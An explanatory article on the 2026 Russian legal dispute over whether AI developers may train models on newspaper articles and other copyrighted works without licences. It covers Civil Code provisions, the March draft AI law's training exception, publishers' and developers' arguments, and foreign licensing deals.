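# Russia's dispute over free AI training on media content

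## How Russian copyright law applied to AI training before 2026

Russia's dispute over AI training on media content concerns whether developers may copy newspaper articles, books, music and other published works to build AI models without asking or paying the rights holders. Law 243-FZ, which the president signed in July 2026, lets the developers of certain Russian models do so. Amendments to the Civil Code that a presidential council considered in November would introduce licences, payment and a right to refuse. As of December 2026, the amendments are still a draft and are planned to take effect on 1 March 2027, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Для обучения нейросетей предложили ввести правила использования авторских произведений* (2026).

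Three state bodies produced these texts. The Ministry of Digital Development, which is responsible for both the IT industry and the mass media, published the first draft law in March 2026, according to www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law on sovereign AI* (2026). The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the rewritten law on 8 July, according to RIA Novosti's *Госдума разрешила обучать ИИ-модели на объектах авторского права* (2026). The Codification Council, a presidential body under Pavel Krasheninnikov, reviews changes to Russian civil legislation. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Павел Крашенинников объяснил, чем займется рабочая группа по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reported that the council set up a working group on AI that same month, with copyright as its first subject.

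All three inherited Part Four of the Civil Code, which governs intellectual property and has no rule about AI training.

### From web page to model

Training means adjusting a model's numerical parameters by running large amounts of collected text, images or sound through it. Most of the legal problems arise earlier, while the developer is gathering this material. In *Copyright Borders in the Era of AI* (2026), Vorozhevich, a legal scholar at Moscow State University, goes through the stages.

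A developer who wants a newspaper's articles as training data can collect them with a scraper, a program that visits web pages and extracts their contents, or request them through an interface that the site provides for other programs. Either way, the developer saves a copy of each article, which counts as reproducing it under Article 1270 of the Civil Code. Reproduction includes recording a work on an electronic medium or saving it in a computer's memory, whether or not the person doing so hopes to make money (FIPS, *Civil Code of the Russian Federation*, in English, with amendments to March 2024).

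Developers then use automated tools to remove explicit or poor-quality material and delete duplicates, partly so that the model does not memorise a text that appears too often. Cleaning does not necessarily create a new copy, but every cleaned version that the developer saves is one. Developers also merge collections and give some of them extra weight. The Pile, a dataset used to train several language models, combines 22 smaller collections, including an archive of nearly five million biomedical articles and a set of complete books.

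Next, software cuts the text into short units called tokens and replaces each with a number. A computer can usually turn the numbers back into the same words, so the tokenised file probably counts as a copy too. Training then begins. The system loads batches of tokens into working memory, predicts what comes next, compares its prediction with the real text and slightly changes billions of numerical weights to reduce the error. The copies in working memory last only moments, but the dataset on disk may last for years. A developer could delete it once training ends, but Vorozhevich notes that large developers often keep theirs for later projects.

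Training produces an enormous matrix of weights. Nobody can open it and read an article, and developers insist that it contains no copies. Foreign courts have reached different conclusions on this point. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society showed that ChatGPT could return long stretches of at least nine well-known songs with web search switched off. A Munich court held that the lyrics were present in the weights, much as an MP3 file holds a song in compressed form. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English judge found that the weights of an image generator neither stored nor reproduced the pictures used to train it.

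The two findings are compatible if memorisation varies from text to text, as the evidence suggests. Vorozhevich cites the US Copyright Office, which says memorisation is more likely when a model has more parameters, the data contains duplicates, the model trains repeatedly on one example, or the example is unusual. On that account, a model is more likely to memorise a wire report that hundreds of sites carry word for word than a feature that appeared once in a regional paper, unless the developer has removed the duplicates.

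A chatbot may also look up an article when a user asks a question and give it to the model along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes a new copy of the article but does not change the model's weights, so a rule that covers only training would not determine whether it is legal.

### The exclusive right and its limits

The rights holder of a work, who may be its author, publisher or another owner, has the exclusive right to use it and to allow or forbid others to use it. This right arises without registration or any other formality, and the rights holder does not have to object to keep it. Under Article 1229, "The lack of prohibition shall not be deemed consent." A newspaper therefore had not consented to AI training just because its site never mentioned AI.

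Paragraph 5 of the same article provides that limits on exclusive rights "are established by this Code", so an exception in a separate statute, such as Law 243-FZ, conflicts with it. Even a limit inside the Code must meet the three-step test, which is also in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The limit may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal use of the work, and must not harm the rights holder's lawful interests without good reason.

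Free use is use that the law permits without the rights holder's consent. American judges decide such cases under fair use, a flexible standard that weighs four factors. Russian law instead has a closed list of exceptions, and the ones most likely to apply do not cover AI training.

- Quotation (Article 1274) permits excerpts for scientific, critical, informational or educational purposes, including excerpts from newspaper articles in a press review. The quotation must be no longer than its purpose justifies and must name the author and the source. A training set takes the whole article and credits nobody.
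- Personal copying (Article 1273) is open to a citizen acting exclusively for personal purposes. A company building a model is neither a citizen nor acting for personal purposes.
- Library copying (Article 1275) lets non-profit public libraries make single copies of individual articles at a reader's request, for science or education. It gives no cover to a commercial developer copying entire sites.

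Temporary copies are a more promising route. Article 1270 excludes them from the definition of reproduction, so they are not technically a free use. The copy must be short-term, and temporary or accidental in nature. It must form an integral part of a technological process whose only purpose is the lawful use of a work, and it must have no independent economic importance. The exclusion easily covers a page that a web browser holds in memory while someone reads it, but it is much harder to apply to a training set.

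### What copyright covers in a newspaper

Newspapers have weaker copyright protection than novelists for part of what they print. Copyright does not extend to facts, and Article 1259 also excludes announcements about events and facts that are exclusively informative, such as the news of the day and television timetables. Because the announcement must be "exclusively" informative, the exclusion becomes difficult to rely on once a reporter adds comment, colour or an original arrangement of the material.

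The other special rule, in Article 1274, lets a periodical or broadcaster republish another periodical's articles on current economic, political, social or religious issues without payment, provided it names the author and source and the author or rights holder has not specifically forbidden it. This is an exception to the general rule in Article 1229 that silence does not count as permission.

Copyright protects only some of what a newspaper publishes. If a business daily reports in two sentences that the central bank has left its key rate unchanged and that the board will meet again in six weeks, nobody owns that text, and a scraper may copy it as freely as a rival newsroom may. A photograph published beside it is protected, because photographs are works in their own right.

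On Monday the same paper runs a 1,500-word article by its economics correspondent on why the bank held back, comparing the decision to an earlier crisis and outlining the disagreements on the board. Anyone can still use the rate and the dates, as well as her thesis, because copyright does not cover ideas. The copyright in her wording belongs to her or, if she has assigned it, to the paper. A competing newspaper could reprint the entire article under the current-affairs rule if it named her and the paper had not forbidden reprints. An AI developer could not rely on that rule to save the article to its disks, because the rule covers republication to an audience, not storage in a private dataset.

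A scraper normally collects both texts in one pass. Even a page of unprotected items may have some protection as a whole, because Article 1260 lists websites among composite works, whose compilers own the copyright in the selection or arrangement of the material. It is unclear how much that would help a publisher whose individual reports are free to copy.

### Did training already require consent?

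No Russian court appears to have ruled on how copyright law applies to AI training before 2026. In *Использование охраняемых произведений при машинном обучении генеративного искусственного интеллекта* (2025), published in a journal of the Higher School of Economics, the Moscow intellectual property lawyer Samartseva describes lawsuits over training as a feature of foreign practice. She hopes that Russian lawyers will settle their views before such claims become common in Russia. Vorozhevich's review of court decisions, submitted in January 2026, covers only American, German, British and Chinese cases. The closest Russian decision concerns AI output. In November 2023, the Moscow Arbitration Court recognised the creative contribution of a team that had made a video with deepfake technology, according to Pakshin's *Replacing Criterion of Creativity with Criterion of Investment* (2026).

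That left the question to scholars. V. A. Chebodaeva, whose work Samartseva discusses at length, gave the strictest answer. She analyzed *Andersen v. Stability AI*, three artists' California lawsuit against the makers of image generators, under Russian law. She concluded that the developer first reproduces the works by recording them in computer memory, then adapts them by applying an algorithm. Both acts need the author's consent under Article 1270. She also found a breach of the author's right to the integrity of the work.

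Samartseva objects that the image generator in that case learned from a dataset by LAION, a German organisation that says it stores only web addresses and text descriptions, not the pictures, which raises the question of whether anyone used the works. But someone has to download the pictures from those addresses before a model can be trained on them, so the objection at most affects who made the copy. According to Vorozhevich's account of a German lawsuit, LAION itself had downloaded images to check them against their descriptions.

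Chebodaeva's claim about adaptation is weaker. Under the Code, adapting a work means creating a derivative one, such as a screen version or a musical arrangement, and a matrix of weights is not obviously a derivative work. But her argument does not depend on this claim, because reproduction alone requires consent.

Vorozhevich wants developers to be free to train, but she reads the existing law in much the same way. She writes that none of the listed free uses covers training, and that a developer taken to court would run a significant risk of losing. The best defence she finds is the rule on temporary copies, but the copying must serve a lawful use, and the Code does not recognise training as one. She suggests that the copying does serve a lawful purpose if the model extracts only ideas and general patterns, which copyright does not protect. Even then, the defence fails if the developer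 keeps the dataset or if the model produces near-verbatim copies of its training material. The Code's condition about economic importance is a further obstacle, because companies sell training datasets.

As a remedy, she proposes adding a new free use to the Civil Code that would let developers, including commercial companies, train on works without paying. It would cover anything lawfully posted online, even without the rights holder's consent to training, and closed databases that the developer can access under a licence or subscription. It would not cover output that reproduces substantial parts of a work, training aimed at imitating one author, or bypassing technical protection such as barriers to scraping. She would probably also exclude the deliberate use of pirate libraries when this benefits their operators.

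The subscription clause may alarm publishers most because, as written, it would let a developer subscribe to a newspaper like any reader and train on its archive, as long as the developer broke no technical barrier.

Her argument depends on the three-step test. She says training is not a normal way of exploiting a work because it turns texts into statistics and gives the public no new place to read them. She adds that payment would be arbitrary, since nobody can work out what each text contributed, and that the remote prospect of an unspecified share would not encourage anyone to write.

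The argument is more convincing for novels than for news. By her definition, a use conflicts with normal exploitation if it deprives rights holders of an appreciable commercial advantage. She mentions OpenAI's December 2023 deal with the publisher Axel Springer, which covers training on the publisher's material. Where publishers can sell such permission, free training deprives them of a possible sale. She also suggests that media articles, as works of low creativity, already have narrower rights, and that automating short news items could push journalists towards analysis. But analysis is the part of a newspaper that copyright protects most clearly, and her exception would allow free training on it too.

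Samartseva approaches the matter through four options that another scholar, A. S. Vasilyeva, had set out.

| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on works whose copyright has expired | Fits the existing law | Models would not reflect present-day needs |
| Add a free use to the Code, with a duty to delete the copies when they are no longer needed for training | No need to negotiate with each rights holder | Requires an amendment to the Code |
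| Buy the exclusive right in each work | A clear record of the training material, and income for rights holders | High cost |
| Take a licence for each work | Balances the interests of both sides | Developers must trace every rights holder, and can hardly tell whose work went into a given output |

She dismisses the expired-copyright option as a step backwards and considers purchases and licences close to unworkable because finding and paying so many authors would cost too much. This cost argument is persuasive for the open web, where a great many writers cannot be traced, but less persuasive for newspapers, where one publisher often controls a large archive and is easy to find.

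Samartseva therefore builds on free use, and insists that it belongs in Part Four of the Civil Code, not in the law on information, which does not apply to intellectual property. As a member of a working group on a draft AI law, she proposed adding a paragraph 5 to Article 1274. It would let developers train on lawfully published works without consent or payment if they let people use the resulting system free of charge. If users could get access only by paying, the developer would need a licence from each rights holder, which she had called unworkable. Because of the word "only", a chatbot with a basic free version and an expensive paid one would seem to qualify for free training, and many commercial chatbots work that way.

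## The March 2026 draft law and its exception for training

On 18 March 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development published a bill that put the training exception in a separate statute on AI rather than in the Civil Code, where Samartseva had wanted it. The exception was open to developers regardless of what they charged. Paschenko (2026), in *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте*, describes the bill as the first officially published AI bill from a federal executive body. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development closes consultation on draft Law* records that the ministry took comments until 15 April. The ministry planned for the law to take effect on 1 September 2027.

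### A bill about all of AI

Training took up one paragraph of Article 13, which dealt with intellectual property. The bill had much wider aims, which the law firm KKMP lists in *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) as faster development and adoption of AI, technological sovereignty (roughly, less dependence on foreign technology), and the security of individuals, society and the state. It covered people and companies that develop, deploy or use AI in Russia, except in defence, state security, law enforcement and emergency prevention. Much of it concerned matters other than copyright, such as who pays when an AI system causes harm, labels on AI-generated video, and cheaper electricity for data centres.

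The draft also created special categories of model. Sovereign and national models would get state support, though KKMP notes that the text named no specific benefits. For a model to qualify, Russian citizens and companies would have to carry out every stage of its development and training in Russia, using datasets that Russians had put together there. The law firm BGP Litigation, in *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), found the same list of requirements for both categories, and Paschenko could not find a difference either.

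Trusted models were those on a government register. State bodies could use only these in their information systems and in important critical infrastructure. A model could join the register only if it processed data solely in Russia and met both the security agencies' requirements and the quality standards of the industry concerned.

A developer did not need any of these statuses to use the training exception. But the rule on datasets would probably have made Russian text more valuable, because a company seeking sovereign status could not simply train on a foreign collection such as The Pile. The oil company Rosneft complained during the consultation that open sources lacked enough relevant Russian-language data, according to Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs*. Newspaper archives are an obvious source of more.

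### What the training clause allowed

Under paragraph 5 of Article 13, extracting information from works protected by copyright or patents would not infringe those rights if done to make a dataset or train AI. Extraction would include using a computer to compare and classify the "patterns, trends and correlations" in the works. BGP Litigation calls this text and data mining, the usual legal name for using software to find patterns in large collections of material. *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте и гражданско-правовые проблемы цифровизации* (Sukhanov, 2026) quotes the paragraph in full.

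The developer, or whoever made the dataset, had to satisfy any one of these conditions:

- They had obtained a "lawful copy" of the work. A printed book from a shop would count, and so, arguably, would an article that a subscriber had downloaded. Sukhanov, a legal scholar at Moscow State University, puts the Russian equivalent of "sic" after the phrase. It describes the copy as lawful, and leaves open whether the developer's way of getting it had to be lawful too.
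- Someone had made the work available to the public. In the Civil Code this expression means putting a work where anyone can reach it from any place and at any time they choose, which describes an article on an open news site.
- The work was "available for analysis". The clause did not explain what this meant.

Two early summaries, KKMP's and Soloviova's *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (2026), leave out the last condition, although it may be the widest.

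Suppose a developer wants to use a newspaper article explaining a central bank decision. If the article is on the open site, the second condition covers it. If it is behind a paywall, the developer can take out an ordinary subscription and argue that it holds a lawful copy. If its scraper got past the paywall instead, the developer could still try to rely on the third condition, because the software did reach the text and the clause contained nothing about technical barriers.

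The clause required the work to have become available to the public, but not that the rights holder had made it available, so even a pirated copy might have qualified for the exception. Vorozhevich's proposal covers both piracy and paywalls more carefully.

Any developer could rely on the clause. Soloviova summarises the bill's definition of a developer as an individual or legal entity engaged in activities such as research, design, training, testing or modification of a model. Neither that definition nor the clause required Russian ownership or a non-commercial purpose. In a later note for businesses, KKMP adds that a company may become a developer by further training an open model on its own data. A bank that trained a Chinese open model further on ten years of business news could therefore have used the exception, as a large AI company could.

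The wording also left some gaps in developers' protection. It permitted "extraction" but did not mention reproduction, which normally requires consent. A court would probably have read the permission to make a dataset as covering the saved copies, since the permission would otherwise have achieved little, but a publisher could have contested this.

The clause also mentioned only copyright and patents. Russian law protects sound recordings, broadcasts and some databases through a separate group of "related" rights. On a literal reading, a developer could have used a song's lyrics and melody but not the record company's recording. A newspaper might also have tried to protect its archive as a database.

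The exception also did not cover what a model produces. In KKMP's view, output that substantially matches the training material would still infringe copyright under the Civil Code. The exception probably did not cover chatbots looking up articles to answer users' questions either.

### What rights holders would not have received

The clause would not have required developers to pay authors and publishers. Sukhanov points out that developers also would not have had to notify them, or to name the author and source as someone quoting a newspaper article must. Authors and publishers would have had no way to refuse. A publisher's notice against training would have had no effect, because the statute would have permitted the training even if the publisher objected.

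Developers also had no duty to tell rights holders which works they had used. The nearest thing to disclosure was a rule on user contracts. According to KKMP, it required companies running AI services to include information about the lawful origin of the training material and a warning that the service might reproduce protected content. A newspaper could not learn from this whether its archive was in the dataset.

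Another paragraph appeared to give publishers more protection. It required developers to guarantee that they did not infringe others' intellectual property while building a model. According to KKMP's summary, developers could use others' materials only in compliance with the law and their contracts with rights holders. A publisher might have argued that its website's terms of use were such a contract. The developer would have answered that training under paragraph 5 was not an infringement. The published summaries do not make clear which provision would have prevailed.

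A more basic problem was that the ministry had put the exception in a separate bill, when the Civil Code allows such limits only in the Code itself. Yet the ministry stated in its explanatory note that the bill required no amendments to existing legislation and fully complied with Russia's treaties.

Sukhanov doubts the second claim as well. The Code's list follows the Berne Convention and later copyright treaties, which Russia cannot rewrite on its own. Under Article 15 of the Constitution, a treaty prevails over a conflicting statute, so a newspaper could have challenged the exception in court even after parliament had passed it. But the treaties allow new exceptions that meet the three-step test, so the newspaper would have had to show that free training failed the test, not only that the treaties have no clause on training.

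### Who would own what AI produces

In Soloviova's translation, paragraph 1 of Article 13 would protect an original creation that met the criteria "regardless of whether" a human or an automated system had made it. The bill left ownership to contracts. A company offering an AI service would have to state in its user agreement who owned the rights in the output, and agree with the model's developer on how those rights would pass between them.

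Lawyers objected because Article 1228 of the Civil Code defines the author as the citizen whose creative work produced the result, and the exclusive right belongs first to that author. A user agreement can transfer a right, but without a human author there is no right to transfer. Originality is a quality of the product, so it cannot identify the author. Sukhanov finds that the rule directly contradicts Article 1228, Article 1347 on inventors, and the international conventions.

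He considers two interpretations of it. The drafters may have wanted to recognise AI indirectly as a holder of rights, which he rejects because a computer program owns no property and so cannot be held liable for its debts. They may instead have wanted to create a new kind of protected object, but then they needed to add it to the closed list in Article 1225, and the bill did not do so.

The rule would have changed little for people who use AI as a tool, like the team in the Moscow deepfake case. It would mainly have affected material that nobody had creatively shaped, such as market reports that a service generates automatically by the thousand. Soloviova, writing for business readers, welcomes the rule as an important clarification for companies that make money from AI-generated content.

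This rule made the training clause worse for newspapers. A developer could train a model on a newspaper's articles without paying, and the owner of a service built on that model could then claim copyright in the reports it generated. Sukhanov complains that developers, service owners and users would decide among themselves who held these rights, without the people whose work was used to train the model.

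### Objections in March and April

Sukhanov presented his criticisms at a Moscow law conference on 17 April, two days after the consultation closed. On 23 April the Codification Council adopted an expert opinion that the bill could not be supported. By Sukhanov's account, the council based its opinion on the defects he describes, and also found that the bill could not replace or change the existing rules of private law. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts found some provisions contrary to the Civil Code and damaging to the foundations of copyright.

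Copyright was only one of the objections. Sukhanov also criticises the bill's rules on harm, which would make developers and service owners liable only if they were at fault. He thinks the law should treat AI as a source of heightened danger, like a car, whose owner pays for the damage even without fault. The council's rejection therefore did not mean that it supported licences. Amending the Code can resolve the complaint that the exception contradicts it, and training could still be free under the exception. The later law dropped the rule on AI-generated results but kept a narrower exception for training.

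Business groups warned instead that the bill would make AI more expensive for companies, delay products, push development abroad and cut Russians off from advanced technology such as diagnostic tools. More than 150 experts took part in the consultation, and the participants Meduza names, citing the business outlet RBC, include Rosneft, the mobile operator MegaFon, the retailer Wildberries and several trade associations.

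They objected mainly to the rules on sovereign and national models. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry and two associations said that no model then operating in Russia met all the criteria, because every Russian-developed one relied on foreign components and open datasets. The Association of European Businesses also objected to making models respect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", arguing that ideas such as "the strong family" are not legal categories. The ministry accepted some of the participants' proposals. Meduza's account of the dispute does not mention training on copyrighted works.

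Meduza also does not name any publisher or authors' society among the participants. Business Magazine's *Media Outlets Fight to Protect Copyrights in AI Training Materials* (2026) includes the newspapers' complaints. It summarizes a Kommersant report published on 4 May, when publishers were already discussing terms with developers and the ministry. The newspapers argued that the bill violated copyright holders' rights and would hinder progress towards the official targets for the creative economy. The ministry replied that it was still revising the text and that it was too early to discuss a final decision.

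### The estimate of higher costs and delays

According to the same summary, media industry participants predict that the law would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20 to 40% and make products take 1.5 to 2 times as long to release.

The attribution of these figures to publishers is doubtful. Publishers were objecting to free training, which makes AI cheaper to develop, so they had little reason to complain that the bill would make it more expensive. The businesses in the April consultation did have a reason. Meduza's account gives no percentages, but it includes the same two warnings of higher costs for companies that implement AI and slower products. The figures probably came from that discussion, and someone later attached them to the publishers' case. Without the original calculation, this remains an inference.

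The figures appear to measure the effect of the whole bill on companies adopting AI, including the costs of replacing foreign models and meeting the rules for trusted models. Business Magazine gives no method or starting point for the calculation and does not isolate any effect of copyright. The figures cannot show what newspaper licences would cost developers, because the March draft did not require developers to buy them.

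## What publishers and AI developers asked for in May 2026

While the ministry was revising its bill, Russian AI developers and large media companies were negotiating over the use of articles for training. The ministry took part in the talks, which the business daily Kommersant described in early May. According to Business Magazine's summary of that report, the publishers wanted to keep their copyright and give developers access only under licence agreements. It names five of them:

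- Komsomolskaya Pravda, a tabloid
- Moskovsky Komsomolets, a Moscow daily
- Kommersant itself
- Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's official newspaper
- Shkulev Media, a publisher of magazines and regional news sites

Kommersant was therefore a party to the dispute it was reporting on. That is no reason to doubt that the talks took place, but the summary sets out the publishers' complaints without naming the developers or giving their reasons. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's presence is striking because the government's own newspaper was opposing a bill that a government ministry had written.

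The March clause would have stopped publishers from suing over training, but it did not oblige them to hand over their archives. This is somewhat narrower than the summary's description of the draft as envisaging the free provision of materials for training. A newspaper could still have sold a developer a clean, well-organised copy of its articles, but it would have had trouble getting much for it because the developer could take the same text from the open site or through a subscription. Publishers therefore needed to change the bill and could not simply negotiate around it.

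The ministry replied that the text was unfinished, so it neither accepted nor rejected licences. It added that it was committed to setting specific AI rules in the laws for individual sectors. Its examples included transport, medicine and education, but not publishing.

New versions of the bill appeared during May, but the reported changes did not settle whether anyone had to pay Russian newspapers for training on their content. On 7 May, www1.ru (2026) reported that one version would have let sovereign and national models train on state data with the approval of two security agencies. Two weeks later, National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that developers could now use "any available datasets". This change was probably a response to businesses that had objected to the rule on Russian-made datasets, and it would have made foreign datasets easier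 to use.

The animation studio Soyuzmultfilm, the Russian Book Union and the national associations for music and animated film also lobbied the government in a joint appeal to Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko. They argued that the draft did not adequately reflect existing law or the way companies already license intellectual property, according to AAKR's *Media Industry Raises Concerns Over Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

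### What a training licence would contain

A training licence is a contract in which a publisher lets a developer copy its articles to train a model. Article 1235 of the Civil Code already limits such a licence to the uses it names. If the licence does not state a term, it lasts five years, and a paid licence has no effect unless it sets a price or a way of calculating one. A Russian newspaper therefore could not assume that a vague agreement to "cooperate on AI" covered training.

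Foreign deals show what the two sides would have to negotiate. The trade publication Press Gazette keeps a running list of these deals, and their terms vary widely.

| Deal | Training | Use in answers | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | Yes | Summaries and short excerpts, with links | $20–25 million a year |
| Le Monde and Perplexity, May 2025 | No | Yes, with a link to each article used | No figure |
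| Reach and Amazon, March 2026 | Articles "support" Amazon's Nova model | Yes, in the Alexa assistant | Depends on usage |
| News Corp and Meta, March 2026 | Meta's AI tools can use the archive, but the announced terms do not mention training | Yes, including new articles | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |

The parties first have to decide which articles the licence covers. An archive gives a developer a large amount of edited text for training, while new articles are more useful for a chatbot that answers questions about current events. The French news agency AFP, for example, gave the AI company Mistral's assistant access to all its text stories in six languages. A Russian publisher would also have to check that it owned the rights to everything it licensed, because freelance articles, agency photographs and reprinted columns may belong to others.

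A licence needs to define the permitted uses carefully. A publisher might allow training but not the display of its articles, or allow only research. Shutterstock, for example, let the video company Synthesia experiment with its library under a research licence, which the two may later extend into a commercial one. A newspaper would also want to know whether the developer could pass the dataset to another company or use it for every future model.

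The term of a training licence is harder to define than that of an ordinary republication licence. A website can take an article down when its right to reprint it ends, but a developer that deletes its stored copies still has a model trained on them, and retraining the model without one newspaper's articles would be expensive. The contract should therefore state whether the developer may keep using the finished model and whether it may build a new version from it.

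Attribution mainly concerns the answers a chatbot gives, rather than its training. A chatbot can link to an article it has just looked up, but it usually cannot trace a particular sentence to specific texts among the millions in its training data.

Prices can be flat or depend on use. Press Gazette cites 2024 reports that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year to license their content for training, while News Corp's deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Some publishers also receive technology. OpenAI gave the US news site Axios access to its tools, as well as money to open four local newsrooms.

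### Payment for training and payment for answers

A fee per use works better for articles a chatbot looks up to answer a question than for articles used in training. If a reader asks why the central bank held its key rate and the chatbot finds and summarises a newspaper's article, the newspaper may lose a visit that day, and the developer can count the use. If the model answers from what it learned in training, there may be no identifiable article to count. For training, the parties can more easily agree on a price for the whole archive, or for a certain number of articles or words.

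The Russian content platform Dzen is starting monthly payments to media outlets for the use of their articles in AI digests, according to RBC's *«Дзен» начнет платить СМИ за использование их материалов в ИИ-дайджестах «Глифа»* (2026). The first payments were due in early December. These payments are for display and do not show that a Russian developer will pay for training, because a platform can pay for each digest and still maintain that training should be free.

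Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) disputes the separation between training and answers, arguing that they are layers of the same value. A chatbot can summarise today's article well only because its developer has already trained the model on a great deal of earlier writing, much of it from publishers who never consented. On this view, a publisher that charges only for answers lets developers train on its work for free. This is a good reason to negotiate both payments together, but the contract still needs to name both uses, especially because the Civil Code treats any use the contract leaves out as forbidden.

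### The publishers' case

Vedomosti, another business daily, explained the publishers' position more fully in June, at the St Petersburg International Legal Forum. Its head of legal affairs, Tanzilya Gurdina, argued that developers should pay under contract for training on high-quality material that newsrooms had spent years creating. Kokurkin's *Право на контент* (2026) reports her argument and was published by Vedomosti, so this account too comes from a newspaper involved in the dispute.

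She complained that, according to the newspaper's data, developers were taking out paid subscriptions, collecting exclusive articles and using them in commercial products. She said this broke both the Civil Code and the subscription rules on the Vedomosti site. She also complained that people who got an answer from a chatbot did not visit the site that had reported the news. She wanted every generated answer to include a direct link to its source, so that users could check it and newspapers could keep their audience.

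The subscription complaint is the stronger argument about training. Under the March draft's "lawful copy" condition, a newspaper could have ended up selling its entire archive for training at the price of one reader's subscription. The accusation is harder to assess because Gurdina did not name the developers or say how the newspaper had identified them.

The investment argument depends on whether free training takes away income that would otherwise pay for reporting. A newspaper could lose a licence sale, or lose readers to a product that its articles helped a developer build. Brookings cites a European Parliament study which found that creators tend to produce less when they discover that developers have trained on their work without paying. This supports the publishers, although a newsroom has to publish every day, unlike a novelist deciding whether to write another book.

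Publishers do not appear to have supported their demand with Russian figures on lost traffic or revenue. Foreign evidence suggests that their worry is reasonable, but it may not fully apply to Russia, where people may use chatbots and search engines differently and different companies run them. In a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, only a third of users said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers, while 28% said they rarely or never did. According to data the institute cites from the analytics company Similarweb, in the year after Google introduced AI summaries in May 2024, more US searches ended without a visit to any website, and news publishers received less search traffic.

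Links may not bring many of these readers back. Brookings reports that publishers with AI licences initially received far more clicks from AI products than those without. By the last quarter of 2025 this advantage had almost disappeared, as click-through rates from AI systems fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. Gurdina's proposal would still help users check an answer, but for newspapers, links would be a poor substitute for payment.

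Publishers lose readers to AI mostly because people read its answers instead of the original articles, and a ban on unlicensed training would not stop that. The publishers needed rules on both training and answers, but their May demand, at least as Business Magazine summarises it, concerned access for training.

### The developers' case

In May 2026, the Big Data Association, a trade body, said in general terms that regulation should not create additional barriers for developers, according to www1.ru. Developers' objections to payment are better documented from later in the year. In August, responding to a proposal for one-off payments, they argued that paying authors could make Russian models more expensive and less competitive, according to BFM.ru's *ИИ-разработчики не хотят платить правообладателям за контент, на котором обучают ИИ-модели* (2026). Vedomosti's *Разработчики нейросетей и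 правообладатели делят контент для обучения моделей* (2026) reported that in November they were still warning of higher costs and restricted access to data.

The cost objection is difficult to test without Russian prices. If a developer paid each of the five named publishers $1 million a year, the bottom of the range that OpenAI reportedly offered in 2024, it would spend $5 million a year. Russian prices would probably be lower, because Russian developers have smaller markets. A large technology company might find this expense manageable compared with chips, electricity and staff, but a small developer could find it prohibitive. The spring estimate of 20 to 40% higher AI costs does not cover licence fees.

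Negotiating licences also takes work, so Samartseva considered individual deals close to unworkable. The Reuters Institute describes the same problem internationally, with a few developers facing hundreds of thousands of separate agreements. This is a weak objection to paying Kommersant, which was already in talks.

Vorozhevich objects that nobody can work out what each text contributed. That matters much less for a fee both sides agree on before training than it would if publishers were asking for a share of the revenue from every answer. Companies buy office software and market data without calculating how much each contributed to their profits.

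Foreign competition is probably the developers' best argument. A Russian rule would bind a company that trained its model in Moscow, but a Russian newspaper would struggle to enforce it against a company in California or Hangzhou. If foreign developers could train on Russian news for free while Russian developers had to pay, the law would disadvantage the companies it was meant to support. Publishers can answer that OpenAI, Amazon and Meta pay some newspapers and remain competitive. But these companies have much more money, and they have not paid everyone. Karen Rønde, who heads the Danish publishers' licensing organisation DPCMO, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google's Gemini do not dispute having trained on Danish news but will not pay for it.

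Payments could harm Russian developers, but that doesn't mean newspapers in particular should bear the cost of helping them compete. The state could subsidise licences, as it supports computing or electricity. It could also make licences cheaper for small companies.

Developers have not wholly opposed paying. At the Eastern Economic Forum in September, Russian technology companies answered "yes and no" when asked whether they were ready to pay for training AI on content, according to Vedomosti's *Техногиганты о готовности платить за обучение ИИ на контенте* (2026).

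### Zhuravlev's view from inside the drafting

On 21 May, Kommersant published an interview with Alexander Zhuravlev, managing partner of the law firm EBR, who was helping to draft the regulation. He said it was hard to call training AI on authors' texts quotation, a remark Kommersant used as the headline, *«Обучение ИИ на авторских текстах трудно назвать цитированием»* (2026).

This fits the Civil Code's limits on quotation, and it also helps the publishers. If training is not quotation, a new exception for training takes a right away from newspapers instead of just clarifying one that developers already have. The government would then need a reason to take it without payment.

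But Zhuravlev could have made the remark without wanting licences, because a lawyer can think that existing law does not permit training and still support a new exception that would. His role also makes him a participant in the dispute, although he was conceding a point to the bill's critics here.

In the same interview, he defended the decision to write a separate AI law. He argued that amending individual statutes might not create a unified system, and that AI had introduced new legal categories just as companies were moving from experiments to mass adoption. He also said Russia could study foreign rules and choose its own approach. He said disputes were becoming more common over issues such as deepfakes, automated decisions and the use of AI to infringe exclusive rights.

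A single AI law is a reasonable way to handle definitions, safety checks and state procurement, but it works badly for copyright, where exceptions belong in the Civil Code. The law could have defined "developer" and left the training exception to a short Civil Code amendment.

Zhuravlev also said the bill would not hold the owner of an AI service liable when a user broke the law with it. If someone got a chatbot to reproduce a newspaper's paid article and then posted it elsewhere, the service's owner might have blamed the user. The publisher would then have had to show that the service itself had infringed its rights by producing the text.

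### Who would gain from licences

The five publishers that Business Magazine names are all large or well known, and foreign experience suggests that such companies would gain first. In The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says the market for training licences is largely limited to high-profile sources such as The New York Times and to companies such as Getty Images that can gather large amounts of content. Madhav Chinnappa, who worked at Google for over a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher.

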